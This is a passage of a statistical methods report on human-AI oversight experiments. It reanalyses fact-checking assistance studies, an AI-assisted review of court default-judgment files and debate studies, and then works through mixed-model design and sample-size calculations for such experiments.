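The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those 280 sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same data, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

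The main experiment tested whether assistance would help people with the 280 uncertain sentences. This was a hard test because the assistant was less accurate on those sentences than the people it assisted.

### Nine kinds of assistance

Raters in one arm worked unaided, and those in the other nine saw some part of the AI's output. The researchers recruited for 256 hours of rating per arm, and nobody worked in more than one arm. All the raters could search the web. The simplest form of assistance was a list of search results. Another added evidence, which was quotes the AI had selected from those results. Six more forms combined the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence in different ways.

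In the ninth form, raters saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This resembles a single-turn debate. The AI had not been trained to argue for an assigned side, and raters had twice as much to read as in any other arm.

The table shows four of the ten arms. "Full assistance" means evidence, reasoning and verdicts, without the confidence score. The figures marked "about" are derived from other published results.

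| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Full assistance | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Accuracy with search results alone was 68.7%. Debate was the only form with lower accuracy than no assistance, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.37).

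A figure caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the benefit of evidence from six points to four. The lower number is almost certainly correct. The average unaided accuracy for the two groups of sentences, weighted by group size, is 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%, and the published regression coefficients also fit 67.3%.

Every form of assistance made raters slower, so some of the six points may come from spending longer on each sentence. In radiology, the FDA raises the same concern about readers who see a case first without AI and then with it.

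### Over-reliance as an arm-by-case interaction

Full assistance raised accuracy by about 15 points on sentences where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong, for an average gain of only 2.5 points. Jain and colleagues call the loss over-reliance, which they define as doing worse with assistance than without it when the AI's verdict is wrong.

Over-reliance is an arm-by-case interaction, because the effect of assistance depends on the sentence. Measuring it requires comparing assisted and unaided raters on the same sentences. Raters in the full-assistance arm scored 86% on the sentences the AI got right and 45% on those it got wrong, but some of that 41-point gap arose because the second group of sentences was harder for everyone. Unaided raters also did ten points worse on them.

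Because of this interaction, the average benefit depends on how often the AI is right. If raters responded to the AI in the same way whatever its accuracy, full assistance would do harm when the AI was right less than about 53% of the time and would outperform evidence alone when it was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was correct on about 88% of all 1,918 sentences, so an experiment on a random sample of them might have ranked full assistance above evidence alone instead.

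Sampling only uncertain sentences makes sense here because the researchers want people to check only those. But a company that had people check every sentence could not assume that evidence alone would be best.

Evidence alone seems to avoid over-reliance. Accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 2.5 points higher with evidence than without it, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of roughly six points to a gain of ten. Jain and colleagues also point out that a wrong verdict can come with sound quotes, so some raters may have drawn the right conclusion from evidence that the AI misread.

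Debate did not cause significant over-reliance either, but it did not help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the debate. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, they could look up the facts themselves.

### The same pattern in other experiments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that crowdworkers relied too much on AI explanations when the explanations were wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, show that an average can hide this overreliance. They had 162 people check 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an AI explanation.

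Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08). The last two columns below are approximate values calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Support | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

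People with AI explanations caught about half as many errors as people with retrieved passages, but they rejected fewer correct answers. The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The analysis compared participants' average scores, so its results generalize to new participants but not to new articles.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers what had helped them assess an AI's fact-checks. Most named the underlying evidence, whether or not the AI was right. These answers show what people say they use, which may differ from what makes them accurate.

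A follow-up to the DeepMind study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker pattern. Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for 122 questions on which it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.21). Because assisted raters did no worse than unaided raters on the questions the AI got wrong, this is not over-reliance as the DeepMind study defines it, although Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call it that. The two gains differ by about 12 points, but the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 7.6 for that difference, so chance could explain it.

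### What each test generalizes to

Jain and colleagues used logistic mixed models, the same kind of regression as in several of the debate experiments, but they included different random terms in different tests. For the nine forms of assistance, the model was

log odds of a correct rating = average + arm + rater

Tests that treat the rater as a random effect have no term for the sentence. Other tests have a term for the sentence or the conversation it came from, but none for the rater. The table shows the widest population each test could cover.

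| Comparison | Random terms | Conclusion extends to |
|---|---|---|
| Nine forms of assistance and no assistance, 280 sentences | Rater | New raters, same sentences |
| AI and unaided majority vote, 280 sentences | Conversation | New conversations, same panel of raters |
| AI alone, people alone and the two combined, all sentences | Sentence, source of the label | New sentences, same panel of raters |
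| Three forms of assistance and no assistance in a later wave, 280 sentences | Conversation | New conversations, same raters |

We can therefore infer from the main result that similar raters would probably also do better with evidence on these 280 sentences. The result doesn't account for the chance that the benefit would have been different on another 280 sentences. It is also specific to the AI outputs used, because everyone in an arm saw the same output for a given sentence.

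The researchers could have treated the sentences as a random effect even though they selected them by confidence. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that a random effect reflects that the experimenter could have used other items, and does not require a strictly random draw from a population.

In the third row of the table, the source of the label is either the AI or people, which is almost the same as the arm, so it would be better to leave that term out.

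Even including a conversation term solves only part of the problem. The terms in these models are random intercepts, which allow some conversations to be harder than others, but those differences largely cancel when the arms are compared. None of the models has a random term for variation in the benefit of assistance, and the right-or-wrong analysis shows that this variation is large for full assistance.

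The omission matters less for raters in the main experiment because each person worked in only one arm. The rater term therefore captures both general skill and any difference in how much people gain from assistance. A full model would have terms for raters and sentences and let the effect of assistance vary between sentences.

Xu and colleagues included random intercepts for participant, question and dataset, and corrected for multiple comparisons, but one of their results is still hard to interpret. They estimated that combining unaided human and AI answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.6 compared with the AI alone (p < 0.001), though the accuracies were about 39% and 38%. When they analyzed majority votes instead of individual answers, no difference was significant. Adding random intercepts does not guarantee a sound analysis, and a large odds ratio needs checking against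 the raw percentages.

### How much variation among sentences would matter

The published estimate for evidence is 0.308 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a correct rating are about 1.36 times as high as without assistance. Its standard error is 0.136, which gives z = 2.27, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Suppose that each sentence has its own random deviation in each arm, on top of its general difficulty, with standard deviation s. The difference between two arms then contains two such deviations per sentence. Averaged over 280 sentences, they add 2s²/280 to the variance:

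standard error = √(0.136² + 2s²/280)

The model used for the test does not estimate s. Xu and colleagues tried standard deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1 for differences in difficulty among items when they planned their study, and the table uses the same values for the interaction.

| s | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0.136 | 2.27 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 2.16 | 0.031 |
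| 1 | 0.160 | 1.92 | 0.054 |

The result stops being significant when s reaches about 0.93. For a sentence that unaided raters get right 67% of the time, with s = 0.5, evidence would raise accuracy to 85% if the sentence's benefit were one standard deviation above average, and lower it to 58% if it were one standard deviation below. With s = 1, the figures are 92% and 41%.

A value of 1 therefore seems high for assistance that only shows quotes and search results. With full assistance, the difference between sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong produces an s of almost 0.6 by itself. With evidence alone, the same difference produces an s of only about 0.1, which would barely change z. Sentences may differ in other ways, such as whether the search found a reliable page, but no published figure shows by how much.

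This calculation is approximate. It assumes that each sentence received the same number of ratings in both arms, and it adds a source of variation to an estimate from a model that did not include it. The published standard error may also be slightly too large, because the model includes differences in difficulty among sentences in the noise, even though most of them cancel when the arms are compared. A proper calculation would require refitting the model to the individual ratings.

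### One success in nine comparisons

The number of comparisons is a bigger threat to the result than the missing sentence term. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the unaided arm, and only evidence had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value that low could be as high as 19%. A simple correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, giving 0.21.

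Such a correction is severe if the researchers expected, before they saw the data, that evidence would work best. They had some reason to expect this, since earlier research had found that explanations and confidence scores do not reliably reduce over-reliance. But they describe several possible outcomes, including one where assistance does harm, and do not single out evidence in advance.

Evidence also may not be the best of the nine forms. It was significantly better than debate (p = 0.003) and showing only the verdict and confidence (p = 0.043), but not significantly better than any of the other six. The smallest of those six differences was 0.141 on the log-odds scale (about three percentage points), which is roughly the size of its standard error.

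A second experiment provides a partial check. The researchers repeated three arms with new raters and offered to double their pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy was 68.9% without assistance and 72.4% with evidence, a gain of 3.5 points (p = 0.35). On the log-odds scale, the estimate was 0.130 with a standard error of 0.138. This is less than half the original estimate, but chance could explain the difference. A smaller effect is also unsurprising because the original was the largest of nine and therefore likely to be an overestimate.

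If the bonus made no difference to the benefit of evidence, the two results can be averaged. The combined estimate is 0.219, or between four and five percentage points, with a standard error of 0.097 and p = 0.024. But the second experiment used the same 280 sentences, so doubling the number of raters reduced only the uncertainty that comes from raters. Variation among sentences adds as much to the variance of the combined estimate as it did to that of the first estimate, and allowing for it with s = 1 lowers z from 2.26 to 1.70.

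The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, but raters with full assistance still did far worse on those sentences. The bonus also made raters slower without significantly raising their overall accuracy, which suggests that evidence does not help only by making raters take more time.

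### Raters who improve with practice

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues tested three forms of assistance on all 1,918 sentences, with a new unaided arm for comparison. Everyone in their rater pool could take part, including people who had done so before, and raters could work in more than one arm.

Unaided accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the main experiment and slightly better than raters with evidence had done before. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. Full assistance with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004), while full assistance without the score made no significant difference.

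The evidence that full assistance did harm is fairly solid. The test has no term for the rater, so it understates the uncertainty, but the difference would still be significant if the true variance were twice as large. Accuracy with full assistance was also about the same as in the main experiment, where it was 67% to 71%, even though unaided accuracy had risen by seven points. Raters had apparently become better at checking facts but did not use that skill when they could see the AI's verdict and confidence.

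The evidence that practice removed the benefit of search results and quotes is much weaker. The estimated benefit in the later wave appears to be 0.112 (standard error about 0.11), which is consistent with no benefit or with one as large as in the main experiment. The change between waves is about 0.20 (standard error roughly 0.17), so chance could explain it.

A smaller benefit would make sense, though. Someone who has learned to find good sources gains less from a list of them, and a higher starting point leaves less room to improve.

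Across all 1,918 sentences, raters with assistance did better than unaided raters but did not match the AI. The AI got most of these sentences right, so the improvement fits the interaction found in the main experiment, where showing the AI's verdict helped only on sentences the AI got right.

### Which raters the result applies to

The population of raters changed between waves. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the raters' experience with this task and with similar tasks for other teams. Selection may also explain some of it, since people who are good at fact-checking may be more willing to return. Following the same individuals across waves would separate improvement from selection.

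A rater term in the model describes how much raters differ from one another at the time of the experiment, so the resulting interval applies to other people with similar experience but not to the same people six months later. Recruiting more raters for the main experiment would have produced a more precise estimate, but still for beginners.

Jain and colleagues avoided a serious error by running a new unaided arm in each wave. Otherwise, they might have compared the later full-assistance result of 70.0% with the earlier unaided result of 67.3% and reported a gain of nearly three points. The comparison with unaided raters from the same wave shows a loss of four points. The New York debate experiment did not have this safeguard.

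An organization should give more weight to the main experiment if it hires a new crowd for each batch of sentences, and to the later wave if it has a permanent staff of fact-checkers. Permanent staff will change as they gain experience, and the assistant will change too. The organization could check whether assistance still helps by having each fact-checker judge a random share of sentences unaided and comparing these judgments with the assisted ones every few months.

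## Reviewing court files with an AI assistant

When someone who has been sued doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff made without hearing the other side. In a debt case, the plaintiff may then be able to take money from the debtor's paycheck or bank account, according to California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case*.

Many of these plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. Section 1788.60 of California's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, forbids a default judgment for a debt buyer that has not supported its claim with sworn business records. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2017) proposed a special form because courts across the state had entered many default judgments that did not meet the requirements.

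The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 such requests a year to its staff, who spend about four minutes on each. The files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to quotes in the file.

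### The readers, the files and the reference answers

The readers were 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned each student to work either with or without the assistant, so no student reviewed the same file both ways. Each student received 12 randomly chosen files and had up to ten minutes for each. The website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

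The test set had 168 files. Three research assistants, also law students, independently checked each file against guidelines written with the court's judges and attorneys, and their majority judgment on each requirement became the reference answer. Agreement among their individual judgments was moderate to substantial, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where they found any defects.

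Unlike most radiology studies, this one did not enrich its sample with defective files. The court had granted a default judgment in every file, and defects were fairly rare.

### Fewer wrong rejections

Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points with assistance, from about 88% to 94% (p = 0.0001). The table gives the counts behind this result, reconstructed from the published precision and recall. Each arm has 204 reviews, and each arrow points from the unassisted count to the assisted count.

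| Requirement | Defects | Defects missed | Wrong rejections | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and within the legal time limit | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
| Debtor's last known address is proven | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Amount requested does not exceed the original complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 | 24% |
| Balance of the debt is proven | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
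| Every later owner of the debt is documented | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt is documented | 0 | | 10 → 4 | 7% |
| A valid sworn declaration is present | 0 | | 7 → 3 | 30% |
| All | 89 | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 | 26% |

Assisted students made 76 fewer errors, including 68 fewer wrong rejections. If the judgments were independent, the drop in wrong rejections would be far larger than chance could explain, but the drop in missed defects would have a p-value of about 0.13. Assisted students also made fewer errors than the assistant did alone (91 versus about 106), though they adopted some of its mistakes.

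A small change in the files can reverse which group misses more defects. An earlier version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) analyzed 217 reviews per arm and reported a 4.9-point gain in accuracy. In that version, unassisted students caught 14 of 17 unproven balances and assisted students caught 13. After the revisions, unassisted students caught 11 of 14 and assisted students caught 12.

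The benefit also looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. The same 76 fewer errors can be reported as a gain of 5.3 percentage points in accuracy, a 6% rise in accuracy or a 46% cut in errors. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that AI support can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those were the largest significant reductions for single requirements in the earlier version, where the overall reductions were about 42% and 26%.

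### What the 204 pairs cover

The 204 units in the main test are pairs of reviews of the same file, one from each arm. For each pair, the analyst averages the seven judgments in each review and subtracts one average from the other, which cancels the file's general difficulty. Some files appear in more than one pair, but this has little effect. If 36 of the 168 files appear in two pairs and the rest in one, even a perfect correlation between pairs on the same file would raise the variance by only about a third.

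A bigger problem is that the paired analysis, as described, has no term for the reader. Each student reviewed several files, but the analysis treats every review as if a different person had written it. Worledge and colleagues don't name the test, but if it behaves like a paired t test, the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.4 points.

In the aortic dissection study, an analyst could treat the readers as fixed and draw a valid conclusion about those five radiologists. That is not possible here because the arms have different readers. The standard error has to allow for differences in skill between the two groups.

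How much this matters depends on how many reviews each student did, which is unclear. With 12 files each, 66 students would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis uses 408, and the paper does not explain the difference. One table refers to "citation-assisted" teams, so there may have been another arm without citations.

If each arm had 17 students who contributed 12 reviews each, a correlation of 0.1 between reviews by the same student would raise the p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.01. The result would stop being significant at a correlation of about 0.24, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly seven points in students' average accuracy. That would be a large spread, but not impossible among beginners. With 33 students per arm, the correlation would have to be more than twice as high to make the result non-significant. The gain in accuracy is therefore probably real, but the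 published p-value overstates the evidence that it would recur with other students.

If each student had reviewed six files with the assistant and six different files without it, differences in general skill would have been removed from the comparison. Worledge and colleagues could also have assigned the files in blocks, as in radiology's split-plot studies, so that several students reviewed each file.

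### Seven judgments about one file

Each arm produced 204 × 7 = 1,428 judgments, but they are far from independent. The same sworn declaration may have to prove the balance, the last payment, the address and the chain of owners, so a student who overlooks one exhibit can get several requirements wrong. Students who run out of time also leave several requirements marked as satisfied, whatever the file contains.

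Worledge and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the seven judgments before the test. If all the judgments were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.05 points instead of 1.4. The difference suggests that errors do cluster within files, with an average correlation of about 0.1. Treating every judgment as a separate unit would have lowered the p-value from 0.0001 to below 0.000001.

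An analyst who wants to keep the requirements separate can use a model such as

judgment = mean + arm + requirement + arm-by-requirement + reader (within arm) + file + arm-by-file + reader-by-file + remaining noise

Requirement is a fixed factor because the law sets the list of requirements. The reader-by-file term accounts for anything that affects all seven of a student's judgments of one file, such as a missed exhibit.

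The correlation also affects decisions on whole files, because failing one requirement is enough to block a judgment. If wrong rejections were independent, an unassisted student would pass about 43% of defect-free files on all seven checks, and an assisted student would pass about 65%. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the figures would be 76% and 87%. Average accuracy per requirement would be the same in both cases, so a study like this should also report how often readers reach the right decision on the whole file.

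### Review time as a second outcome

Assisted students spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, which implies a drop from about 5.8 to 4.3 minutes per file. The time savings were significant for five requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%, but not for the chain of owners or the agreement to the debt. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant saves most time when a reader would otherwise search many pages for one fact.

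The p-value for time is about 0.00000000025 if reviews are treated as independent, but some people consistently read faster than others. With 17 students per arm and a correlation of 0.5 between one student's times, the p-value would be about 0.02. Analyzing the logarithm of time often helps, because it reduces the influence of a few very slow reviews and gives the result as a percentage saving.

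The time limit also links the two outcomes. Because 94% of the reference answers were "satisfied", a slow student would usually get credit for requirements they never reached. An experimenter should record unfinished judgments separately and report their number in each arm.

A court can handle more files if assistance makes readers faster at equal accuracy. If it makes them more accurate but slower, it prevents errors but takes more staff time. The invented figures below, for three readers who work in both arms, show why averages are not enough.

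| | Accuracy | Minutes per file | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 90% → 90% | 6 → 4 | Faster, equally accurate |
| Reader B | 84% → 92% | 4 → 5 | Slower, more accurate |
| Reader C | 88% → 82% | 5 → 3 | Faster, less accurate |
| Average | 87% → 88% | 5 → 4 | |

On average, assistance makes these readers slightly more accurate and 20% faster, but no individual reader fits that description. Dividing accuracy by time would be even more misleading, because it would give the best assisted score to reader C, who may simply be accepting the recommendations. A chart with one arrow per reader, from unassisted to assisted accuracy and time, would show all three patterns. The default-judgment study lacks the data for such a chart because each student worked in only one arm.

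A non-significant difference in accuracy is also not enough to support a claim of "faster at equal accuracy". Nielsen (2025) describes an experiment with law students in which AI highlighting made legal work more efficient. Worledge and colleagues reported that the time saving was 30%, with no measured loss of quality. To show that quality held up, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they could tolerate and show that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

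### Weighting errors by their consequences

A student who accepted every requirement without reading the files would have made 89 errors, two fewer than the assisted students and 78 fewer than the unassisted ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of this work if it favors accepting everything unread. The court itself had been close to accepting everything. In a random sample of 92 requests, it rejected none on these requirements, though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

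A wrong rejection delays the debt buyer, who may have to amend the claim, and makes the court review the file again. A missed defect can lead to wage deductions for someone who owes less than the judgment requires, or owes nothing. The harm from a missed defect is hard to undo. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer. According to Sacramento Superior Court, someone who never received notice of a debt buyer's suit has at most 180 days after learning of it to challenge the default.

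One remedy is to count each missed defect as w wrong rejections and add up the total cost.

| | Defects missed | Wrong rejections | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 89 | 0 | 89 | 890 |
| Unassisted | 22 | 145 | 167 | 365 |
| Assisted | 14 | 77 | 91 | 217 |

Unassisted review is better than accepting everything if a missed defect counts as more than about 2.2 wrong rejections. Assisted review has a lower weighted error total than unassisted review at any weight, but the weight w changes which requirements benefit most. Assistance barely reduces the number of errors in checking the amount requested against the complaint, from 20 to 19. At w = 10, however, this check benefits most, with its weighted error total falling from 83 to 28. For the debtor's address, assistance does more harm than good if w is above 16.

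The AUC would not reward a reader who accepts everything, but it does not reflect how many files a reader actually rejects, and it cannot be calculated for the two requirements that had no defects. A weighted error score can replace it in the Obuchowski-Rockette model, with one average score for each reader in each arm. The people responsible for the court's decisions should choose the weights before anyone sees the data, and results should be reported for several sets of weights so that others can apply their own.

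High weights make the result depend on a small number of defects. If the judgments were independent, the overall benefit would be 5.0 times its standard error with equal weights but only 2.7 times with w = 10. Defects also differ in seriousness, and the most serious are the rarest. Only 11 of the 204 pairs involved a defect that should have prevented a judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late. Unassisted students caught the defect in eight of these pairs, and assisted students caught it in nine.

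## How to model and size an oversight experiment

Six oversight experiments each arranged their readers, cases and AI output differently. The last column of the table gives the widest population that each study's main test could cover.

| Study | Readers | Cases | Assignment to arms | Transcripts or AI outputs | Random terms in main test | Conclusion could extend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
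| Michael and colleagues | 19 | About 107 questions in human debate, 61 in human consultancy | Unbalanced | New for every judgment | None; a check adds the judge | New judges, same questions and debaters (from the check) |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 47 questions | Readers and questions in every arm | Fixed transcript in static arms; written during the session in interactive arms | None named | New judges and new questions, after reanalysis |
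| Rahman and colleagues | 68, of whom 51 judged debates | 121 claims | 51 readers in both arms, consultancy first; claims in both | New for every judgment | Judge | New judges, same claims |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 in debate and consultancy | 100 subtopics in ten topics | Readers in one arm, subtopics in both | One debate per subtopic, in two orders; new consultancies | None | New people and subtopics, same ten topics |
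| Jain and colleagues | Online raters, 256 hours per arm | 280 sentences | Readers in one arm, sentences in all | One per sentence | Rater | New raters, same sentences and outputs |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | 168 files | Readers in one arm, files in both | One per file | None; reviews paired by file | New files, if students hardly differ |

None of the six studies reports a main test that treats both readers and cases as random, but their designs are often better than their analyses. Five of the studies put the same cases in both arms, so the cases' general difficulty cancels out. Khan and colleagues also balanced the readers, so an analyst could use those readers' judgments to draw a conclusion about new judges and new questions. Reanalysis can do less for the COVID-19 study because debate always came second.

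When readers questioned a consultant or debaters, each session produced new text, but in the fact-checking and court studies everyone in an arm saw the same output for a given case.

The CriticGPT experiments don't fit in the table because their main outcome was other people's ratings of written critiques. A full analysis would need random terms for the writers, the raters and the programs.

### A default design

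Most two-arm comparisons can use a design in which every reader works in both arms, every case appears in both arms, and no reader sees the same case twice. Khan and colleagues used a four-arm version of this design. The schedule below is for 20 readers and 100 cases.

| | Cases 1–25 | Cases 26–50 | Cases 51–75 | Cases 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers 1–5 | Assisted | Unassisted | | |
| Readers 6–10 | | Assisted | Unassisted | |
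| Readers 11–15 | | | Assisted | Unassisted |
| Readers 16–20 | Unassisted | | | Assisted |

Each reader makes 25 judgments in each arm, and each case gets five judgments in each arm, so readers' general skill and the cases' difficulty cancel when the arms are compared. The experimenter assigns readers to groups and cases to sets at random, then mixes assisted and unassisted cases within each session so that practice doesn't favor one arm. Readers can get feedback during training, but they should not learn the correct answers during the test.

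If several questions concern the same story, each reader should judge only one of them.

Radiologists usually read every case in both arms, which removes one more source of noise. *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (Wen and Gallas, 2021) shows that taking the difference between one reader's two measurements of a case removes the reader's general level, the case's general level and the way this reader tends to see this case. If two different readers measure the case, the reader-by-case effects remain. The default design uses different readers despite the extra noise, because a person who has read a debate may remember the arguments for months.

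The design is unsuitable if working in one arm changes how people behave in the other. Someone who has just caught an AI assistant making several errors may check more carefully when they next work alone. In that case each reader should work in only one arm, and the experimenter will need more readers.

### The full model

For right-or-wrong judgments, the full logistic model is

log odds of a correct judgment = average + arm + reader + case + arm-by-reader + arm-by-case + transcript

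Arm is a fixed effect, and the other terms after the average are random effects. The analyst can include the transcript term only if some cases have several transcripts and some transcripts have several readers.

The equation has no error term because chance enters when the model turns a probability, such as 75%, into a right or wrong answer. It also has no reader-by-case term, because each reader judges each case once and a reader's particular difficulty with a case therefore cannot be distinguished from a slip.

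The model's estimate for arm describes the effect of assistance for a typical reader on a typical case, which differs slightly from the average gain across all readers and cases. Suppose assistance raises the log odds of a correct judgment from 1.0 to 1.6, so that accuracy for a typical reader and case rises from 73% to 83%. If readers and cases together vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, average accuracy rises from about 68% to 77%. The average gain is then nine points instead of ten, and the difference grows as readers and cases become more varied. A study should report the average gain in percentage points alongside the odds ratio.

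### How many readers, cases and judgments

Sizing is easier on the percentage scale. A single right-or-wrong judgment with 75% accuracy has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The table divides this variance among the sources in the model, using invented but plausible values.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.0025 | Readers' skill has a standard deviation of 5 points |
| Case | 0.013 | Cases' difficulty has a standard deviation of 11 points |
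| Arm-by-reader | 0.002 | The benefit varies among readers by 6 points |
| Arm-by-case | 0.02 | The benefit varies among cases by 20 points |
| Residual | 0.15 | Everything else |

The DeepMind fact-checking study offers one clue about the arm-by-case variance. The benefit of full assistance differed between sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong. That difference implies that the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across sentences, or an arm-by-case variance of about 0.012. The benefit may vary less when the assistance shows no verdict.

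With R readers, C cases and N judgments in each arm, the default design gives

variance of the difference = 2 × (arm-by-reader variance / R + arm-by-case variance / C + residual variance / N)

The reader and case variances are missing because they cancel. Each of the other terms shrinks with the number of independent draws behind it, and the factor of 2 is there because both arms contribute. For 20 readers, 100 cases and 500 judgments per arm, the calculation is

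2 × (0.002/20 + 0.02/100 + 0.15/500) = 2 × (0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0003) = 0.0012

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 3.46 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The smallest difference this experiment can reliably detect is therefore 9.7 points.

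An experimenter who treated the 500 judgments in each arm as independent would calculate the variance of the difference between arms as 2 × 0.1875/500 = 0.00075 and expect to detect a difference of 7.7 points. The experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about 60% of the time.

| Design | Readers | Cases | Judgments per arm | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
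| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 500 | 9.7 |
| Twice the readers | 40 | 100 | 500 | 9.3 |
| Twice the cases | 20 | 200 | 500 | 8.9 |
| Twice the judgments | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 8.4 |
| Twice the cases and judgments | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.4 |

Doubling the judgments helps most here because the residual is the largest of the three terms. But with 20 readers and 100 cases, the limit is 1,000 judgments per arm, when every reader has judged every case once, in one arm or the other. Going beyond that requires more cases or more readers. Doubling the cases adds no reading time, though someone has to find the new cases and establish their correct answers. With 200 cases and 500 judgments per arm, each case gets five judgments, so half the cases get three assisted and two unassisted judgments and the other half get the reverse. This imbalance barely changes the result.

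Reading time is easy to underestimate. Rahman and colleagues report that a session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. At that pace, the starting design would take 183 hours in total, or about nine hours per reader, and the last design in the table would take twice as long.

Using the same people and the same cases in both arms matters more than any of these increases. If the 20 people are split into ten per arm, their differences in skill no longer cancel, and the detectable difference rises from 9.7 to 12.2 points. If everyone works in both arms but each arm gets a different 50 of the 100 cases, it rises to 12.9 points.

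The same arithmetic applies to a claim that assistance saves time without reducing accuracy, which calls for a noninferiority test. Hillis and Schartz show that the test's sample size depends on the true difference in accuracy plus the margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. If assistance makes no difference to accuracy and the margin is five points, an 80% chance of showing noninferiority requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. That would take nearly four times as many readers, cases and judgments as the starting design.

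### Where the variances come from

A pilot is the best source of estimates for these variances, but it has to be large. Even the full starting design would estimate the arm-by-reader variance with a standard error of about 0.003, which is more than the assumed value of 0.002. Its estimate of the arm-by-case variance would be 0.02, with a standard error of 0.007. Planners should therefore try several values for the variances. If the benefit varied among readers by ten points, as the logistic model for the New York debates implies, instead of six, the detectable difference would be 10.8 points.

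Researchers often have more pilot data than they use. Khan and colleagues collected 2,362 human judgments while refining their protocol, more than twice as many as in the final test. Researchers can estimate variances from such judgments if the protocol doesn't change too much afterwards.

Simulation is useful when the formula doesn't fit, for example because readers judge unequal numbers of cases. The experimenter generates artificial judgments from the full model with a known effect, analyzes them as planned, repeats this a thousand times and counts how often the test finds the effect. For studies that use confidence ratings and the AUC, *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) provides an algorithm that converts the Obuchowski-Rockette estimates from a real study into settings for a program that simulates ratings. Hillis and colleagues advise users to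 check that the simulated data reproduce the original estimates, because the match is only approximate for some inputs and the algorithm finds no solution for others.

### Adding transcript variance

The residual of 0.15 includes the luck of the transcript. Suppose that accounts for 0.03 and the remaining 0.12 is noise in individual judgments. With T transcripts in each arm, the formula becomes

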